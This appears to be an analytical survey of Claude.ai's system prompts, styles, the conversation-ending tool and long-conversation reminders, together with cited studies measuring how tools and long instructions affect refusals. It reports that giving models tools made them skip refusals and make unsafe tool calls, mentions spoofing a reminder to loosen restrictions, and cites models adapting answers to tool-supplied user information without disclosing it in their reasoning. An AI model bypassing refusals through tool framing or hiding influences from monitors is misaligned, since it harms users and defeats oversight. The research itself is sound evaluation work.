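A style is a ready-made or custom set of writing instructions that the user picks from a menu. In May 2025, the choices were Normal, Concise, Explanatory, Formal, Scholarly Explorer and any style the user had defined. The extracted Claude 4 prompt that Willison read ends with a section on how styles work. When the user selects a style, the app adds its instructions on tone, vocabulary and so on to the text the model reads, inside a tag named userStyle, and Claude applies them without any change to the model itself.

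If a user's request conflicts with the style, Claude follows the user's latest instruction outside the style. Someone who has chosen Concise and then writes "explain this in detail" should get a long answer. If they keep asking for long answers or seem frustrated, Claude should tell them that a style is active and that they can change it in the app. The style must never make an answer less complete, correct or helpful.

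That last condition is hard to satisfy with the Concise style because a shorter answer usually leaves something out. Claude has to judge which omissions matter, and another model given the same instructions could judge differently.

The 2025 rule is harder to apply to the preferences that users save in the settings. A preference for thorough answers is an instruction outside the style, so under a literal reading it should override Concise. But the user may have written the preference months ago and picked Concise this morning. If so, the style is the better guide to what they want now. The passages Willison quotes don't resolve this case. They also don't rank a style against the core prompt, although the two can conflict. Fable 5.1's published rule on brevity, for example, is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the Explanatory style.

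These rules are more than a year old, and the published prompts of 2026 mention styles and preferences only as features the user can change. Anyone studying Claude's tone in the app should at least record the selected style and any saved preferences. A researcher who left the Formal style on by accident could describe a stiff, reserved persona that most users never see.

### How Claude ends a conversation

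Claude could end chats long before the 2026 prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), published on 15 August, presented the feature mainly as part of the company's work on AI welfare, the question of whether models have interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic was highly uncertain about the answer and regarded the feature as a precaution with little downside.

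After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it, but they can start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

The Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 covered the conversation-ending tool briefly. If a person became abusive or unkind, Claude was to stay polite, but it could "insist on kindness and dignity" and end the conversation after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September doesn't mention the tool, and Willison reads the new text as no longer encouraging Claude to leave. However, Fable 5.1 described a longer procedure to him, which it attributed to a separate block.

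| | Announcement, August 2025 | Fable 5, published prompt | Fable 5.1, Claude's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending the chat | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | Abuse or unkindness toward Claude | Persistent abuse or harmful behaviour |
| What Claude does first | Tries several times to redirect the conversation | Gives one warning | Tries several times to redirect, then gives a clear warning |
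| User asks Claude to end the chat | Claude may do so | Not mentioned | Claude checks that the user knows it is permanent, then ends it if they say yes |
| User may be about to harm themselves or others | Claude must not end the chat | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A rude user would get quite different treatment under the two Fable procedures. Fable 5 could warn the user after one insult and end the chat after the next. Under the procedure Fable 5.1 described, if "several" means three, Claude would try to redirect the conversation after each of the first three insults, warn the user after the fourth and end the chat only after the fifth. Unkindness alone might not be enough for Claude to end the chat under that procedure.

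The Fable 5.1 column comes entirely from Claude's report of its own prompt. The report is plausible because it resembles the announcement and because *Tag Structure* has a separate section for the tool. But Claude could have learned about the announcement in training and repeated it. The request for confirmation and the warning that names the problem aren't in the announcement, so they are the details most likely to come from a real block, if Claude didn't make them up.

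A user could easily check part of the account by opening twenty new chats in the app and asking Fable 5.1 to end each one. If Claude asked for confirmation nearly every time, its description would at least match its behaviour. If it closed the chats without asking, the description would be wrong.

Anthropic may have removed the sentence about the tool to resolve a conflict between instructions, rather than because it had become more tolerant of abuse. If Fable 5 already had the longer rules in a separate block, Claude was given two procedures with different numbers of warnings, and deleting the shorter one would have fixed that. The Opus 4.6 prompt of 9 November has the same wording on abuse as Fable 5.1's and also omits the tool, so the new treatment isn't unique to one model. Whichever explanation is right, someone who read only the published Fable 5.1 prompt would have no reason to expect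 Claude to end a chat.

### Reminders in long conversations

The memory and style instructions are in place when a chat begins, but reminders can arrive later. Anthropic names six reminders in its published prompts, and the long-conversation reminder most obviously relates to persona. Anthropic says it helps Claude keep to its instructions over a long conversation. Claude should follow it when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

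Anthropic also promises never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. This matters because reminders appear at the end of the user's message, where a user could type a convincing imitation. Claude should therefore be wary of any tagged text there, especially if it encourages Claude to abandon its values.

There is little good evidence on how the reminder affects Claude's tone. Fitzgerald argues in *The Long Conversation Problem* that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic. He also argues that letting users see the safety mechanism at work is harmful in itself. This is an opinion piece, and the reminder's wording may have changed since it was written. Users also can't easily separate the reminder's effect from that of a long chat, since a model's tone may drift over many turns anyway.

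Timing would help separate the effect of the reminder from that of the conversation's length. Length would be the more likely cause if Claude's manner changed gradually over fifty messages, and the reminder would be more likely if the change began at the message where it first appeared and lasted. A stronger test would be to replay the conversation through the API up to that message and have Claude reply many times, with and without the reminder. The researcher would need a reliable copy of the reminder's text, which is unpublished.

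### What comes from training

Anthropic trains Claude's character before any system prompt applies. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, the company argued against training models to claim they have no opinions, because they do pick up opinions in training and denying it would make them seem more objective than they are. Under a similar instruction in the published Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude needn't deny having political opinions, though it may decline to share them. Since this trait may also come from training, Claude might well keep it if Anthropic deleted the instruction.

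In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told the model to treat its consciousness as an open question and not to claim definitely to have or lack experiences. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has no such passage. If Fable 5.1 still answers this way without any system prompt, training is the obvious explanation. An unpublished instruction is a serious possibility if it does so only in the app.

The conversation-ending tool involves both training and instructions. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model was consistently averse to harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations in simulated chats when it could, which looks like a disposition from training. The exact number of warnings looks more like an instruction, since Anthropic could change it from one published prompt to the next.

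Anthropic's reports compare the safety of its models with and without the app's instructions. Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of harm. Some of Mythos 5 and Fable 5's answers about suicide and self-harm had also become worse, and Anthropic says that updates to the Claude.ai prompt largely dealt with this. A person in distress could therefore get noticeably different responses from Claude in the app and through the API. However, many of the relevant rules are in the published core, so these results don't measure how much the unpublished blocks contribute.

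The same kind of comparisons would work for persona, and some require no extracted text because users can turn off several of the features.

| What a user notices | Possible source | Observation that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude knows the user's job and projects | Memory | It stops when the user pauses memory and opens a new chat |
| Claude is unusually blunt with one person | A saved preference, or training | It remains, or not, with memory paused and preferences cleared |
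| Claude writes stiffly | Selected style | It stops when the user returns to Normal |
| Claude leaves an abusive chat after one warning | Training for leaving, the prompt for the number of warnings | Through the API, Claude still leaves when it has only a bare tool, but the number of warnings varies |
| Claude becomes stricter late in a chat | Reminder, or the length of the chat | The change remains, or not, in a replay without the reminder |

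To test the conversation-ending tool, a researcher could give Claude a function through the API with only the description "Ends the conversation". Suppose Claude used it in 30 of 50 scripted abusive chats, sometimes with no warning and sometimes after three. The researcher would then add Fable 5's sentence about a single warning and repeat the test. If Claude gave exactly one warning in nearly every chat it ended, the sentence would account for the number of warnings, and training would account for most of Claude's willingness to end chats.

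Switching a feature off in the app is a cruder test, because the app may change more than one passage at once, as it does with web search. If Claude became less warm with memory off, the cause could be the missing notes about the user, the missing instructions on how to use them, or some other change in the core text. Testing a new account with memory on but nothing stored would help narrow this down, since Claude would presumably have the instructions but no notes.

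## Measured effects of tool text and long instructions on model behaviour

Extracted prompts show what Anthropic tells Claude, but not how much those instructions change its behaviour. Rules in the tool text affect behaviour if the model follows them, but tool text could also have unintended effects. A model with tools might refuse less often regardless of its instructions, and thousands of words about files and citations might make it overlook a rule elsewhere in the prompt.

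Nobody seems to have published a study that removes Claude.ai's feature blocks one at a time. Patsakis and colleagues state that their results describe documents, not the behaviour of any deployed model. The available experiments used different prompts, most of them much shorter, and many tested only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Whether models obey the rules in their prompts

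Safety reminders in a system prompt can greatly change how some models behave and barely affect others. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version without tools and versions in which the model had tools, such as for placing trades or changing a student's grade. The system prompt was neutral, contained safety reminders, or encouraged the model to use its tools. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval.

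The table covers only harmful requests that a model refused in chat. It shows how often the same model made an unsafe tool call when it received the matching request with tools.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
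| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |

The reminders halved the average rate, from 32% to 16%. Three models accounted for nearly all of the drop, and Mistral's rate barely changed. Each percentage is based on at most 128 requests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The requests with tools also named the tools, so the gap between chat and tool use partly reflects different wording. This doesn't affect the comparison between system prompts.

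Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the rate of unsafe calls for Mistral but lowered it for Llama. It can therefore be hard to predict from an instruction's wording whether it will increase or reduce unsafe calls. Claude's search block restricts harmful sources but also encourages tool use, with instructions to search in many cases without asking.

The best evidence for Claude is Anthropic's finding that the Claude.ai prompt improved how some models handled harmful requests and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Prompt text therefore seems to affect Claude's safety too, although the finding doesn't separate the effects of the published core from those of the unpublished blocks.

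Willison's informal comparisons of the app and the API in May 2025 are anecdotal, but they suggest what a prompt can and can't do. In one, Claude Opus 4 couldn't give its exact model name through the API, because the name comes from the app's prompt.

He also asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many Rs are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly in both places. The prompt for the previous model, Claude 3.7, had told Claude to number the letters before answering. Anthropic removed that instruction for Sonnet 4, which evidently didn't need it for this word.

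The third check was a modified riddle. In the classic version, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The modified version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. In both the app and the API, Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then gave it another old instruction from the Claude 3.7 prompt, written to prevent this kind of mistake, which told Claude to quote every premise of a puzzle before answering. Sonnet 4 still got the riddle wrong.

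### Refusals with and without tools

Giving a model tools can make it refuse less often, even if its instructions don't otherwise change. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of adding tools has this effect. They gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for AI agents, and moved from plain chat to full tool use in steps. The table shows how often each model refused.

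| Model | Plain chat | Prompt encourages tool use, but no tools | Tools visible, model told to answer in prose | Model told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
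| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Mean | 92.2% | 94.3% | 76.5% | 53.0% |

A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when the models had no tools. Refusals fell in all eight models once they were given the definitions of seven general tools and the tools for the harmful task, even though the instructions told them to reply in ordinary English.

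The scoring changed at the same point. In the first two conditions, another language model judged the answers, while in the last two, a program checked for calls to the harmful task's tools. The program might miss a harmful answer written in prose, so the real drop could be larger than the table shows. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable, which Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

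They also derived a measure from a model's internal activity during chat that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The measure still worked fairly well when the model had tools, so the models still distinguished harmful requests, but they refused only if the signal of harm was much stronger. Gupta and colleagues found that a related signal, associated with refusing, was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call at all.

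One of these experiments included Claude models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined text with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket with a question about how to do this. The models answered once without tools and once with four tools, for labelling images, zooming in on them, reading text in them and running code. GPT-5.2 classified each answer as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human judges on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

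All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% and Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 25.5%. The rise was smallest for GPT-5.4 (2.3 points) and largest for GLM-5V-Turbo (12.6 points). Takehi and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 68.7%" is the relative increase for GLM-5V-Turbo on one of the three test sets, where its failure rate rose from 24.9% to 42.0%.

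The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tested the five proprietary models with short prompts and with longer ones that set out a procedure for reasoning and using tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the short prompts and 4.2 with the longer ones. Using the longer prompts added at most half a point.

The content of the tool results doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, and the failure rate stayed almost the same, at about 34%.

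Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results make the original request less prominent. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, even among requests that the model had refused without tools. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that decides to refuse immediately has no reason to call a tool, so making few calls could be a result of refusing rather than its cause.

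In a second, more convincing test, repeating the request and the image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. If that is a relative change, it would undo about half of the average rise.

Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the harmful requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% with Agentic Vision, Google's built-in system for working with images. This rise was larger than that of any model in the main comparison. This test is closer to a commercial product than the main comparison is, but the researchers couldn't control Agentic Vision's tools, so they can't say what caused the difference.

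These results probably apply to Claude.ai in direction, but not in size. In the experiment, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had only four tools, all for images, and none of the rules that accompany tools in the app, where Opus 4.7 listed 23. The search block instructs Claude to decline some requests that it might otherwise accept, while having tools may make it accept some that it would otherwise decline. A comparison between the app and the bare API would measure the sum of both effects. If they cancelled out, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the tool text had no effect.

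If visible tool definitions are enough to lower refusals, Claude's behaviour could in principle change mid-conversation when a search loads a deferred tool. The experiments kept the same set of tools throughout, so they don't test this.

### Following many instructions at once

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows, but the limit has risen quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the results. The best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Some reasoning models included almost all the words up to a certain number and then got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's share declined steadily.

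Those numbers are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models did so well with 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list to thousands. At 5,000 words, far beyond the point where the 2025 models had begun to fail, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. Arize has a commercial interest in the subject and promises a formal paper later, but its repeat of the test on three older models roughly matched the original results.

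An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, tested more varied rules. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, wrote short essays under rules that set the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and that listed required and forbidden words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules tested. The table shows how often the two Claude models followed all the rules in an essay.

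| Number of rules | Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| 80 or more | 0% | 0% |

Arize measured the share of instructions followed, while Eliav measured how often an answer had no mistakes at all, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would follow all 500 rules in only about 0.7% of its answers (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

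Still, Sonnet 5's decline was steeper than the increase in the number of rules alone would predict. It followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays. If each rule had stayed equally easy to follow in a longer list, it should have followed all 40 in about 77% of essays (0.938⁴), but it did so in only 23.8%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but the gap is large enough to suggest that each rule became harder to follow as more were added.

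Instructions from real products are more complicated than those in either test. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions for AI agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best model in that study completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Models did worst with constraints that had a complex structure and constraints in tool descriptions. The weakness with tool descriptions is relevant to Claude.ai because much of its unpublished text is about tools.

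The average extracted Claude prompt has 20,215 words. If it had as many constraints per word as the instructions in *AGENTIF*, it would contain about 140, well into the range where Eliav's models never produced a perfect answer. But Eliav's models had to satisfy every rule in every essay, while most of Claude's rules don't apply to most requests. For example, the ban on song lyrics doesn't affect an answer about taxes. Each of Claude's answers probably has to satisfy far fewer than 140 rules, though nobody has measured how many.

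*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at once and found that growing conflict between them was an important reason performance fell. Two short rules in Claude's prompt that conflict over where to put a 15-line script might therefore cause more trouble than a long list of software libraries.

Conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding rules can make a model less reliable even when they don't conflict. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rules for replacing certain words in a meaningless text. The rules couldn't conflict, and a program determined the right answer for every word. Based on 642,430 replacements, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%.

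It is harder to say whether length does harm when the number of rules stays the same. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the same five models an invented reference work at different lengths and asked them about facts in it. They answered simple questions almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. The extracted prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are shorter than that, at roughly 19,400 and 42,200 tokens. A newer Claude model could therefore probably find a rule in a prompt of this length, but finding a rule to answer a question is easier than remembering to apply it.

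Long texts did change how the models handled false claims. Eliav gave them a wrong fact about the reference work and asked whether it was right. Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens, but it declined in 14% of cases at 16,000 and 70% at 64,000. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 6% at 16,000, then rose to 79% at 512,000. The models typically said that they had too little information; they were not refusing for safety reasons. The long text was a source of facts, not a set of instructions, so a Claude.ai prompt of the same length might not have this effect. Even so, anyone counting refusals in long prompts should separate "I can't help with that" from "I don't have enough information".

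Extra text can also cause refusals by accident. Arize found that Opus 4.7 often returned an error marked as a refusal when the list of required words was long. Arize believes one of Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted to chance combinations, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize had to remove alarming words from the vocabulary and still had to repeat many requests. In such cases the prompt can change the refusal rate by triggering a classifier rather than by changing the model's own response.

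### Where the text appears

The same words can have different effects in the system prompt and in the user's message. Eliav tested 160 rules in both places. Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference, so results from one Claude model may not hold for another.

The order of the rules also mattered, at least for 2025 models. According to Kutomanov's summary of the original IFScale results, models given 150 to 200 rules broke those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning. The feature blocks in Claude's prompt seem to come after the core text, so Claude would be more likely to break their rules if the same effect applied. It may not apply, since newer models can handle much longer lists.

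A model may also use text from a tool without saying so. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, before asking for advice or an opinion. The information appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned a decision to adapt the answer to the user.

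The answers followed the user's preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the information arrived. In the answers that did, all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model.

Gema and colleagues also tried two system prompts. Asking the model to say where relevant information came from narrowed the difference for seven of the 15 models. Telling the model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by no more than 7 points for any model.

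The study did not include Claude, and it tested tool results, not tool definitions. But Claude also receives personal information through tools when it searches past chats. If it behaves like the tested models, it may adapt an answer to something in an old conversation without mentioning this in its reasoning. A researcher who relied on that reasoning to identify the effects of the search would then miss some of them.

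Repeating instructions late in a conversation can help models follow them. Kutomanov describes two studies of long dialogues. In one, with up to 50 turns, models' accuracy in following even a single instruction fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last. In the other, repeating all the instructions at the end raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder also comes at the end of the user's message, so it probably relies on the same effect, but neither study tested it.

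### Training as an alternative explanation

Someone could object that training determines nearly all of Claude's behaviour and the prompt only describes what Claude would do anyway. The length of the unpublished text would then matter much less than it seems.

Some of the evidence supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 could count the letters in "strawberry" after Anthropic removed the instruction, and the old instruction about puzzles didn't correct its answer to the riddle. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, the difference between two successive Claude models was larger than the effect of tools on either. Without tools, Opus 4.7's rate of failing to refuse was 7.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, while adding tools raised each model's rate by less than 5 points. The models differ in more than their safety training, but those differences don't come from a prompt in this experiment.

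Training can also change how a model uses tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models on examples of refusals in ordinary text, without tool calls. For three combinations of model and training method, they found evidence that the refusals carried over to tool calls, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. In other cases, two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and a third got stuck repeating itself. The researchers ran each combination only once and call the work a pilot.

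Gupta, Rodríguez, Takehi and their colleagues each compared the same trained model with different text or tools in its input. Training alone therefore can't account for the differences, and the strong version of the objection is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate, for example, fell from about 94% to 55% when its input included tool definitions. Training determined how the model would react to the definitions, but they had to be present for the rate to fall.

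How strongly a model reacts to a text depends heavily on its training. The same kind of safety reminder lowered Gemma 3's rate of unsafe calls by 22 points and Mistral's by 2. We therefore can't use results from open-weight models to determine how much a particular block changes Claude's behaviour.

The objection is also more plausible for some of Claude's instructions than for others. Claude would probably be polite without a rule about politeness, but it couldn't know the date or the names of its tools without reading them. The limit of fewer than 15 quoted words is a less clear case. It is too arbitrary for Claude to have arrived at by itself, but Anthropic could have trained Claude on conversations that included the rule. Claude might then have learned to keep to roughly that limit even without the text, or only when the text is present. The published experiments can't show which, because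 none of them used Claude's search block.

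## What is lost when researchers rebuild Claude.ai from the published prompt

A researcher could measure what the search block does by sending Claude the same requests through the API with and without it. The results wouldn't necessarily match Claude.ai's behaviour, though, because the app adds much more than one block. Few researchers test the apps themselves. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Of those studies, 96% mainly used an API.

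The same model can refuse a request on the website and answer it through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs and explained that a score would lend the claims scientific credibility. Through the API, the same model version gave a score of 25 every time. Anyone who had used only the API would have concluded that Opus 4.1 doesn't refuse this request. The comparison can't show whether the refusals came from the core prompt, an unpublished block or something outside the prompt.

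### Five conditions between the bare API and the app

A researcher could narrow down the cause by adding the parts of the app in stages.

| Condition | What the researcher adds | What a change from the row above can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bare API | Only the user's message | (Starting point) |
| Core prompt | Anthropic's published text, with the date filled in | The effect of the published rules |
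| Feature text | Extracted instructions for search, files, memory and so on | The effect of the unpublished wording |
| Working tools | Tools that run and return results | The effect of using tools and reading their results |
| The app | Everything Anthropic adds | The combined effect of whatever the reconstruction lacks or gets wrong |

Tests on the bare API show how the trained model behaves without the app's instructions, so they can support a claim such as "Fable 5 refuses a fifth of these requests by default". Any bullet points or warmth in the answers come from training or from the wording of the request.

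With the core prompt, the researcher can test Anthropic's published rules. If Claude uses fewer bullet points, swears less or declines to name a diagnosis compared with the bare API, the core prompt is the cause. For Fable 5, this setup is enough to study lists in ordinary chat replies, since turning on search doesn't seem to change the rules on lists.

Adding the feature text lets researchers test rules that Anthropic hasn't published, such as the ban on song lyrics, but it also gives Claude instructions for tools it can't use. Claude may say it is about to search, write a fake tool call, or apologise for lacking the tool. A study of formatting could count how often Claude tries to create a file, but it couldn't show what Claude would have put in the file.

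Once the tools work, the researcher can examine the files, follow the links and count how often Claude cites a page it should have avoided. They can also give Claude invented notes about a user and see whether it treats the user more familiarly. The tools are still substitutes, and a different search engine will return different pages.

Only tests of the app itself can support claims about what users experience, and only for the accounts, settings and dates studied. But the app is the worst condition for finding causes. If it behaves differently from a reconstruction with working tools, the difference could come from errors in the extracted text, from anything the researcher couldn't copy, or from both. Matching behavior doesn't prove that the reconstruction is accurate, because two errors could cancel each other out.

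### What the reconstruction leaves out

Most published studies use only the bare API or the core prompt. The table lists what a reconstruction from the core prompt lacks and the errors to expect as a result.

| What is missing | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Rules that exist only in feature blocks | Too few refusals to quote lyrics or link to extremist pages, overlong quotations, and too much text in the chat instead of in files |
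| Tools and buttons that the core text mentions | Advice that makes no sense, and apologies that a grader may count as refusals |
| The date | Mistakes about ages and recent events, and possibly more hedging |
| The version of the core for chats with search on | Too many warnings about outdated knowledge, and too many answers of "I don't know" about Anthropic's products |
| Memory, preferences and styles | Too little variation between users, and a more distant manner than regular users see |
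| Classifiers, reminders and rerouting | Too many or too few refusals, depending on the model and the topic |

The core text is written for people using the app. In the published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude that people reach it through a web, mobile or desktop chat, that it can suggest turning on web search, and that it can mention the thumbs-down button to someone unhappy with a refusal. A person who talks to Claude through the researcher's own program doesn't have the web search switch or the thumbs-down button.

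The problem is worse for models such as Opus 4.7, whose core prompt tells Claude to call tool_search before it denies having a capability. Without that tool, Claude has to break the rule or pretend to follow it. If it answers "I can't look that up", an automatic grader may record a refusal even though Claude was willing to help, which would make Claude seem more restrictive than it is.

The date is easier to restore. The Fable 5.1 prompt has the placeholder {{currentDateTime}} where the app presumably inserts the time of the conversation. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from the inserted date. If the researcher leaves the placeholder unfilled, Claude can't tell whether its knowledge is one month old or ten, and it would have to guess the age of a child born in March 2020.

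Filling in the actual date of each run would match the app, but the prompt would change during the study. Using one date throughout and reporting it is better for comparing conditions. The researcher also has to guess the date format, since Anthropic doesn't say whether the app inserts the weekday or time zone.

Which version of the core prompt researchers use matters most in studies of uncertainty, because the published version has Claude hedge where the version used with search turned on has it look up the answer. A better grading method wouldn't correct for this difference.

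A reconstruction without memories treats everyone as a new user with no saved preferences, and averages can hide the resulting error. If half of Claude's regular users have asked it to be blunt and half to be gentle, the average tone of its replies could be about the same as in the reconstruction, even though almost none of those users get that tone.

### Layers that no prompt contains

Some refusals happen before the model writes anything. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions through the API on RareBench, a diagnostic test. Each time, the API returned no text, only a stop reason of "refusal". The seven remaining answers were too few to measure the model's diagnostic ability.

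According to Anthropic's release documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the blocked questions. The researchers found no sign of this in their tests, where the API listed Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refused questions. If the app does reroute such questions, as the Opus prompts suggest, its users would get an answer where API users get none. An API study would then overstate how often app users get no help. It could also attribute to Fable cautious answers that app users receive from Opus.

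Blocks of this kind can depend on trivial details. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the API blocked some harmless requests to Fable 5.1 that contained a row of forty digits, and gave "cyber" as the category. It blocked 44% of these requests when spaces separated the digits and none when the digits ran together. The researchers saw no such blocks with Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5. Someone who adds thousands of words of extracted text could therefore set off a block by accident and mistake it for Claude obeying the text. Researchers can easily tell the two apart if they record the stop reason.

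Leaving out reminders can cause the opposite error. If the intellectual property reminder makes Claude refuse requests for lyrics in the app, a reconstruction without it will refuse too few of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can reliably correct for this without knowing the reminder's wording and what triggers it.

Researchers can't be certain they are testing the same model that runs in the app. Anthropic might serve a slightly different version through the API, or use different settings for how long the model reasons.

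### Two studies that used a stand-in prompt

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmless requests that trigger the wrong habit in a model. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

Their program searched for these cases in rounds, each with about 360 generated requests that varied in features such as a technical subject or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. Another language model scored the replies, and the program then favoured the features of the worst failures in the next round. Murray and colleagues also tested Claude with Anthropic's published system prompts in its context, and it failed much less often. They call these the full system prompts, although Anthropic publishes only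 the core of each.

The result indicates that, for these requests, failure rates from the bare API don't reliably predict the rates in products that include the core text. The rate in Claude.ai can't be inferred from it, because the feature blocks there could reduce failures further or cause new ones.

How the program chose its requests also limits the comparison. If it searched for failures without a system prompt, it picked requests that happened to go wrong in that setting, and almost any change to the setting would make some of them go right. Small wording changes lowered the failure rates only slightly, so this selection effect probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A fairer test would run a second search with the prompt in place, since the core text may cause failures of its own.

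The other study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), compared chatbot apps directly with the APIs that stand in for them. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions from nine tests to seven chatbot systems and to the closest matching APIs. They used new accounts, started a new chat for each question and switched off personalisation. For Claude, they also switched off all tools. All three Claude models scored lower in the app than through the API, by 3.7 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, 2.6 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.4 for Opus 4.6.

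They then added a system prompt to the API requests. The table shows how the two Claude models in this part of the study scored on four of the nine tests. Higher scores are better. On the sycophancy test, a high score means that Claude seldom sided with both people in the same quarrel.

| Test | Model | Bare API | API with prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
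| Sycophancy | Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Factual knowledge | Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 58.5% | 49.9% |
| Factual knowledge | Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| Social bias | Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Social bias | Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Common misconceptions | Opus 4.6 | 97.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
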